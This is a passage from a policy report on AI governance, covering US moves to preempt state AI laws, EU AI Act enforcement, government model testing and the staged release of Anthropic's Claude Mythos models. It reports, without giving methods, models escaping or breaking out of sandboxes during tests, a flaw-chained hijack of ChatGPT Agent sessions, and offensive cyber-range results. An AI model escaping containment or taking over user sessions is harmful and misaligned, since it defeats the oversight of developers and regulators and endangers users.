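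Congress could preempt state AI laws, but it left preemption out of two bills in 2025, according to Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one broad proposal.

### What Executive Order 14365 does instead

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to 50 different sets of rules and to state laws that put "ideological bias" into models. It gives federal officials several ways to pressure states.

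| Measure | Who acts | Deadline | Can it override a state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The attorney general | 10 January 2026 | Only if a court agrees |
| List of "onerous" state laws | The Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | The Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No, but the state may lose the money |
| Conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | No, but the state may lose the money |
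| National disclosure standard for AI models | The Federal Communications Commission | Start work within 90 days of the list | Possibly, if Congress has given the commission that power |
| Policy statement on deceptive AI outputs | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | No, though a court might find its reasoning persuasive |
| Proposal for a national law | White House advisers | None | Only if Congress passes it |

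For the other grants, a state could keep an objectionable law and sign an agreement not to enforce it while receiving the federal money.

The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when pork producers challenged California's rules on meat from out-of-state farms. It held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. An AI law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike would therefore have a decent chance of surviving.

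Under the FTC theory, the administration argues that if a state makes a company adjust a model to reduce bias, the model's answers may become less truthful and so deceive customers, which the FTC Act forbids. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes that commentators call this theory untested. The theory also assumes that the original answers were true. A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions may repeat that company's mistakes, and correcting it could make it more accurate.

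The order exempts child safety laws, data centre rules and states' own use of AI only from the proposal for a national law, so the Commerce Department could still list a child safety law as onerous. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) reports that in February the White House sent a memo opposing Utah's HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have made developers of large frontier models publish safety and child protection plans. The memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reason.

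### Can an agency attach an AI condition to broadband money?

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021, with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion remains after states planned their construction projects. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) lists some of the uses senators had in mind for this money, including workforce training, telehealth and technical help for small rural businesses. Executive Order 14365 tells the Commerce Department to deny these "non-deployment funds" to states with onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

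Federal law may not allow agencies to withhold money from states because of their AI laws. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised him to.

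The 2021 broadband law doesn't mention AI regulation. It lets the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, approve additional uses of the money, and the government could argue that this gives her wide discretion. But it isn't obvious that authority over how the money is spent includes authority over which AI laws a state may have.

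If the government got past that problem, a court would apply the tests from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition. Under *Dole*, a funding condition must:

- serve the general welfare;
- be clear to the state when it decides whether to take the money;
- relate to the purpose of the grant;
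- not make the state violate the Constitution;
- not be so heavy that the state has no real choice.

The AI condition is weak on clarity because states planned their programmes under the 2021 law and learned of the condition four years later. The government could reply that it hasn't released the leftover money, so a state can still decline it, although each state already had an allocation.

The connection to the grant's purpose is also weak. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband projects and AI services that need fast networks, which looks like preparation for this test. In *Dole*, a higher drinking age made the roads safer, but it is hard to see how repealing a rule on hiring software would help connect a rural home to broadband.

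The federal government would probably win if a state argued that the funding condition was coercive. Missouri has $900 million at stake, less than 2% of the roughly $50 billion it spends in one year. When the Supreme Court found a condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states stood to lose all their Medicaid funding, typically more than 10% of their budgets, every year.

On balance, a state would have a good case, mainly because Congress never set the condition. House Democrats also told NTIA in March that withholding the money would be an unlawful impoundment, a refusal to spend what Congress has appropriated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). But a court may be reluctant to rule on any of this until NTIA turns a state down.

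### Has any state lost money?

There is no public sign that any state had lost broadband money over an AI law by early December 2026. NTIA missed its March deadline to say which states were ineligible and how the others could spend their shares. In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

The September notice only announced another round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* reports that NTIA left other uses of the money to later guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026) estimates that the new round could take up to $2.4 billion. NTIA wants to see what that round costs first, and states and the agency each have three months for their parts of the work,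 on top of the time for bidding. The rest of the guidance therefore seems unlikely before spring 2027.

Meanwhile, every state is waiting for the guidance, whether or not it regulates AI. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million in non-deployment money, roughly ten times what it received for construction. In September, Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led a letter pressing for the guidance.

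The threat has still influenced some legislators. Missouri lawmakers feared losing the $900 million and hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company is always liable for harm an AI model causes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana representatives pulled or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them, though the White House's opinion may have mattered more to them than the money. NTIA's chief of staff had said that only a "handful" of states' laws were at issue, but there was no list of them, so cautious legislators had reason to avoid any bill that might be affected.

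Both of those states have Republican legislatures, so the pressure may work best on the president's allies, who were unlikely to pass the strictest laws anyway.

NTIA has gone further with a different condition, requiring states that want construction money to agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price laws against participating internet companies. Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026) reports that California took $1.4 billion in November while insisting that it still wanted to enforce its rules. NTIA did not change its position, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). That dispute is about telecommunications, but a state could try the same approach to an AI condition, taking the money and contesting the terms afterwards.

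### Did federal pressure change Colorado's law?

Executive Order 14365 singles out only one state's AI law, Colorado's. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses using them also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's likely effects.

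The order claims that this law may force models to produce false results. That overstates the law's effect, because it required reasonable care and did not prescribe any particular answer. However, a company might well decide that changing a model's outputs was the safest way to comply.

In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law before it took effect on 30 June, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because its definition of discrimination excluded companies' use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

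Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement in May. The new law drops the general duty of care, the risk programmes and the assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal pressure alone doesn't explain Colorado's retreat, although the administration got much of what it wanted. Colorado was reconsidering its act before the executive order. Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024, and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement in March 2026, after the order but before xAI sued.

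The June date also gave legislators a reason to act in May, with or without a lawsuit. Colorado businesses had lobbied against the act throughout. The Justice Department may have strengthened their position or persuaded a few reluctant legislators, but nobody can show from the public record that Colorado would have kept its original law without federal pressure. The broadband threat is an even weaker explanation, since the Commerce Department had named no state as ineligible.

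### The state laws that advanced

Other states have kept or added rules for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden's order used, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, explain how they followed it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The act protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

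Governor Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months before the executive order, so the law isn't evidence that California defied the order. Two more California laws took effect in 2026: AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data, and SB 942, on marking AI-generated content.

New York is a better test because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after the executive order. Its final version closely follows California's act but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois went further with a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its published plan, whereas California relies mostly on developers' own accounts.

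Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. It is hard to say whether they would have done even more without the warning, but the abandoned Louisiana bills suggest that some would have.

### California's purchasing order

States can also use their own purchasing. Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, and news reports sometimes made it sound like a new set of rules for AI companies. It does not itself add a term to any contract. It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications for AI suppliers. A supplier would attest to its policies and explain its safeguards against:

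- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
- harmful bias in its models;
- violations of civil rights and civil liberties, including free speech and freedom from unlawful surveillance.

These would be self-reports, like the vendor forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, so the state would still need to test the products.

N-5-26 also responds to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier that month. It requires the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain risk designations. If the officer thinks one is improper, California can issue guidance so its agencies can keep buying from the company.

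A state generally has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because it is spending its own money. But in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts, because Congress had imposed its own sanctions on Burma. Congress has passed no such statute on states' AI purchases. The White House's legislative proposal of March 2026 would not have Congress interfere with those purchases either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

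### One national rule or many state rules?

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a frontier model is largely the same product in every state. If California makes a developer change how it trains a model, people in Texas get the changed model even though they didn't elect California's lawmakers. Following many laws is also expensive, especially for small companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom adds that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

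Defenders of state laws usually reply that states can try out rules while Congress argues. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces hurried, useless reports, other states can choose California's 15 days. A bad national rule would be harder to escape. Some Republicans also favour state action. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill, wants a national framework from Congress but thinks states should be free to protect people until there is one. Texas, a Republican state, passed its own AI law with support from both parties.

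The complaint about conflicting laws is stronger for some companies than for others. Mondaq counts more than 100 AI laws that 38 states adopted in 2025, on matters including employment, health care and elections. A company that sells hiring software nationwide may have trouble following them all. Frontier developers face smaller conflicts, because the California and New York acts have similar requirements and a developer can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. The heaviest duties do not apply to start-ups.

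The main preemption proposals don't match this pattern well. They would mostly stop states from regulating how developers build models, where there are few state laws, and leave in place many rules on how people use AI. The best argument for this division is that rules on building a model affect the whole country. That argument is reasonable, but the division would do little to help the hiring software company.

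### Preemption bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

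The sponsors later split up the draft to get it through committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the legislation would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version and preempt AB 2013 and parts of SB 942.

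Then Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal rule. The earlier draft would have barred states from adding their own rules on development. Under the new version, Illinois could keep its audits if they were tougher than the federal ones.

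Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would set minimum rules for companies everywhere, but not the single standard that they and the White House have asked for. Trump could also veto it.

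## When do instruments strengthen one another?

Trahan's rewritten bill would make federal and state rules work together. Other instruments already support one another, usually with less planning. The European Union has backed a voluntary code with fines, American officials use the same model tests for several purposes, and some state laws reward companies for following a voluntary standard.

### What signing the EU's code changes

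The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 generally requires them to document the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

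The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides more, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

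Companies can refuse to sign the code and can withdraw at any time, but the duties in the Act apply to them either way. Signing mainly changes how they prove that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can rely on the code to show compliance, and officials will focus on whether it follows the code. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance another way, such as a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The code still influences companies that rejected it, because officials can use it as the point of comparison.

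### What the Commission can demand

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers instead, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" even now. Since 2 August 2026 the office has had other tools if talking fails. It can:

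- demand documents and other information;
- demand access to a model and evaluate it;
- tell a provider to reduce a risk;
- tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls many of these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

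The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model ask for its source code, its weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which could stop a developer from learning the test questions. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

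### What it has demanded so far

The European Commission sent its first information requests under the EU AI Act in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training data summary nor joined the informal dialogues. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use after release.

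In October the Commission turned to the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents but that the AI Office found them insufficient. It then sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November.

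Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

This is fairly good evidence that the statute strengthened the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code but still gave officials less than they wanted. Without the Act, the AI Office could only have asked again, which is all the White House can do under its Accord. But the replies are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained much more than the first documents. No one has shown that the requests led either company to make its models safer.

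The companies may also have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and all of these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. A company could answer that even this duty starts only when the model goes on sale.

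Signatories of the code agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. If judges decide that the Act doesn't cover internal tests, signatories will face no fine for breaking the code's commitments about those tests.

Enforcement also takes people. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire independent experts and, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), is building secure environments where it can test models itself. Until these environments are ready, the Commission will probably depend heavily on what developers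 and their outside evaluators report.

### One test, several users

In the United States, CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. K&L Gates says the evaluations focus on national security risks such as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The first agreements, in 2024, gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, and the centre planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

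A developer therefore learns what CAISI found in its own model. Other parts of the government can learn about national security risks through a task force that the Commerce Department set up in November 2024, whose members include the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. The public sees only what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish. In late 2024 CAISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, but few of CAISI's other evaluations seem to have led to a full public report.

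The tests have changed products. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with an attack on the model itself could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. This worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that testing by CAISI and the British institute had led it to restructure some of its safeguards against jailbreaks. Both companies described these cases while praising the partnership, but their accounts are more believable because they had to admit weaknesses.

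It is much less clear that CAISI's tests have affected a model's release. OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT Agent when CAISI reported the flaws. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a model because of a CAISI result, though one might have done so without announcing it.

Without the agreements, CAISI could buy ordinary access to a closed model after release, but it would have no right to see the model earlier or with its safeguards removed. CAISI was able to test DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's permission because anyone can download them. OpenAI's own staff or outside researchers might eventually have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws, but CAISI found them first, so the agreement at least shortened the time that customers were exposed.

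The same results can also be useful where CAISI has no authority. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the European Commission is asking developers what access they give external evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. If CAISI tells a developer to fix a flaw and the developer does nothing, CAISI can't punish it, but the developer might have to explain itself to the Commission, which can. So far this is only a possibility, since no published reply shows a company using a CAISI test as evidence or having to account for one.

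### How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two frameworks from the Obama administration to examine why some voluntary rules become binding law and others disappear. Liu wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit.

The success was the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Obama ordered it in 2013, and NIST published it the next year as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganized federal agencies' yearly security audits around the framework's five functions. The change needed no new law, and each agency already had a chief information officer responsible for security. In 2017 President Trump made the framework compulsory for agencies and gave them 90 days to report on its use. An agency with a poor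 report risked losing part of its technology budget.

Government contractors followed, and then Ohio, Utah and other states gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security matched a recognised standard. The framework is still voluntary for most private companies.

Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began in 2012 as seven voluntary principles. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry thought the draft was too strict, consumer groups thought it had too many loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it.

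Liu attributes the difference to who had to obey. The president controls federal agencies and can set terms for contractors, so the cybersecurity framework could spread without Congress. The privacy principles were meant for companies across the whole economy, and the government had no budgetary or contractual leverage over most of them. This explanation is sensible, but two cases can't prove it, especially since privacy was also the more divisive subject. The evidence is strong that agencies would not have been required to use the framework without the audits and the 2017 order. It is weaker for private companies, because Liu gives no figures on how many adopted the framework before and after, and some would presumably have wanted a common security standard anyway.

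Liu sees Executive Order 14409 as a possible first stage of the same process, since the government is also a large buyer of AI. But the framework under the order is secret and its benchmark is classified, so it would be very hard to write either into an ordinary contract or a state law. Auditors, contracting officers and state legislators could cite the cybersecurity framework because NIST had published it.

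### NIST's AI framework in contracts, statutes and courts

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a much better candidate. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. K&L Gates reports that companies use the framework in contracts and to vet suppliers. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares how states have used the framework and similar standards.

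| State | What the law does with outside standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gives companies a defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one |
| Montana | Requires a risk framework that considers outside standards when a company uses AI in critical infrastructure |
| California | Makes frontier developers disclose whether, and how far, they use recognised standards |
| New York | Makes frontier developers disclose how they handle such standards |
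| Colorado | The 2024 act required a risk programme in line with NIST's framework or an equivalent; the 2026 replacement dropped the programme |

These laws give the standards very different weight. A Californian developer could comply by disclosing that it uses few of them, while Texas gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's framework. The framework would be available in Texas without the law, but companies would have less reason to follow it. Nobody appears to have measured whether more Texan companies now use it. A standard's legal backing can also be reversed, as happened in Colorado before the original act had taken effect.

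Courts are a third route. A hospital might use an AI tool to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and the tool might overlook a man having a heart attack. His lawyer could then point out that NIST advises organisations to measure how often such systems fail and that the hospital never did. A jury could treat NIST's framework as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, though the framework wouldn't decide the case.

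Fryc goes further and claims that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The cases cited don't show this. They establish the general rule with other products and settings, including a school playground, and nearly all of them are older than NIST's AI framework. The one recent AI case, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, supports a separate point about treating AI as a product. Judges will quite likely use the framework this way, but there is no good evidence yet that they have.

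### Weak standards and large companies

The main objection to combining instruments is that a second instrument will strengthen a bad rule as readily as a good one. NIST's AI framework sets no pass mark, so a company could follow its steps carefully, find a serious risk and accept it. If a law then treats following the framework as a defence, the state may find it harder to act against the company than if the framework had never existed. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would extend this kind of protection to lawsuits over defective products.

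Large companies may also gain an advantage because they can send people to drafting meetings, pay for documentation and negotiate their own testing agreements. The five developers with CAISI agreements are all large or very well funded. A start-up would find it harder to spare engineers for weeks of government tests.

The reply on company size is fairly convincing for frontier AI, because the EU's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and California's heaviest duties don't apply to start-ups. Small companies have more reason to worry about contracts, because a customer can require suppliers of any size to follow NIST's framework. Even so, following one public standard may be cheaper than answering a different questionnaire from every customer.

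Courts don't have to accept weak standards. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugboats had none. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can fall behind. Fryc cites later cases in which manufacturers followed industry standards but were denied the usual benefit of doing so because they knew about a remaining danger. Courts are less free to reject weak standards where a legislature has written a defence into a statute, since a judge may then have to accept a standard that has become outdated.

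The EU's code can change more easily than a statute. The AI Office must review it at least every two years and can propose updates sooner. Two years is a long time, though, at the pace of progress the UN panel cited. Existing signatories would also have to agree to any new version, because the Commission can only invite them to sign it.

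## What did each instrument do when Claude Mythos appeared?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos models went through a restricted release, tests by two governments, a Pentagon exclusion, an executive order and an export ban. The dates and published test results are well documented, but any claim about what would have happened without one of these steps is an inference. Much of the detail about the export ban comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how people saw it.

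### April: Anthropic restricts its own model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", and the worry was hacking. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

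Anthropic gave members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, access to Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them and reports that they would test Mythos against their own products and look for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic, a private company, held the model back through technical architecture, in the form of tiered access. No statute or order required this, so it would probably have done the same whatever governments did. It may also have had a commercial reason. White House officials later claimed that Anthropic was short of computing power, which would have made a small release convenient, but the company denied it.

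Some evidence suggests that the head start helped. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude models in 2026 "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find" (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mozilla could have made the same fixes with a public version of Mythos, but attackers would have had the tool at the same time.

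### April and May: the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute was able to check some of Anthropic's claims. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

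A cyber range is closer to a real attack, because the model has to combine many steps across a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

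Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Project Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would therefore have cost between $2,500 and $12,500, ignoring any discounts, which a criminal gang could afford if it could get access.

But the ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The model also failed a range called "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before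 reaching the equipment.

In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. Solving "Cooling Tower" at all is better evidence of improvement.

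The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had estimated in February that AI cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" that trend. GPT-5.5 was available to the public by June, so Anthropic's restriction could not have kept strong hacking abilities scarce for long.

AISI's tests are not known to have changed the model or who could use it, and Anthropic had restricted access before AISI published anything. The tests mainly gave other governments and companies a reason to believe Anthropic wasn't exaggerating to attract customers. Like an advisory panel, AISI could only inform people, but it had run its own experiments.

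### April to June: the White House changes course

The White House wanted wider government access to Mythos but did not want Anthropic to extend access to more companies. Amodei met officials there on 17 April, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes the White House calling the meeting "productive and constructive". By the end of the month, officials were objecting to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the report of this objection to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg.

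The White House blocked wider access to Claude Mythos over concerns about both security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. They presumably feared that more customers would leave less for the government. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and said it was still discussing additional users with officials.

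The objection seems at most to have delayed the expansion. By June around 200 organisations had access, and the programme had members in more than 15 countries, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026). The White House may have approved the additions or stopped objecting, but neither side has made the negotiations public.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review of frontier models. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) calls it a major shift from a more hands-off approach and reports that Mythos partly inspired an *earlier* proposed order, which Trump backed away from. It is reasonable to infer that Mythos also influenced the signed order. But OpenAI's models were improving quickly too, so the administration would probably have faced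 the same question within months even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

The order had no visible effect on the next Mythos models. Anthropic released them a week later, when the government still had almost two months to finish the framework. Anthropic says US officials helped test the safeguards before that release, but the company had been giving CAISI access to its models since 2024, so those tests would probably have happened without the order.

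### Federal use during the Pentagon's exclusion

The National Security Agency was among the organisations using Mythos Preview in April, according to The Decoder. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

This was probably lawful, because Judge Lin had blocked one designation in March and the department had not taken the step needed to apply the other broadly. That conclusion is an inference from the court record, since the terms on which the NSA got the model are not public.

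Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 April that the White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models, including Mythos, despite the designation. A person quoted by Axios said the reason was that other agencies didn't want to be bound by "what was effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". The report describes only a draft and doesn't show that the guidance took effect.

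Procurement therefore had little effect on Mythos. The exclusion lost Anthropic defence business, but it did not change how the model behaved or keep it out of an intelligence agency. If Mythos had been an ordinary model, the White House would have had much less reason to repair its relationship with Anthropic so soon after Trump told every agency to drop the company.

### June: the launch and suspension of Fable 5

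On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with some attempts at distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers.

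Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without such a handover, and admitted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the arrangement, arguing that the public's alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. This argument is persuasive up to a point, because a user who loses Fable's help in 5% of sessions is better off than one who never had it.

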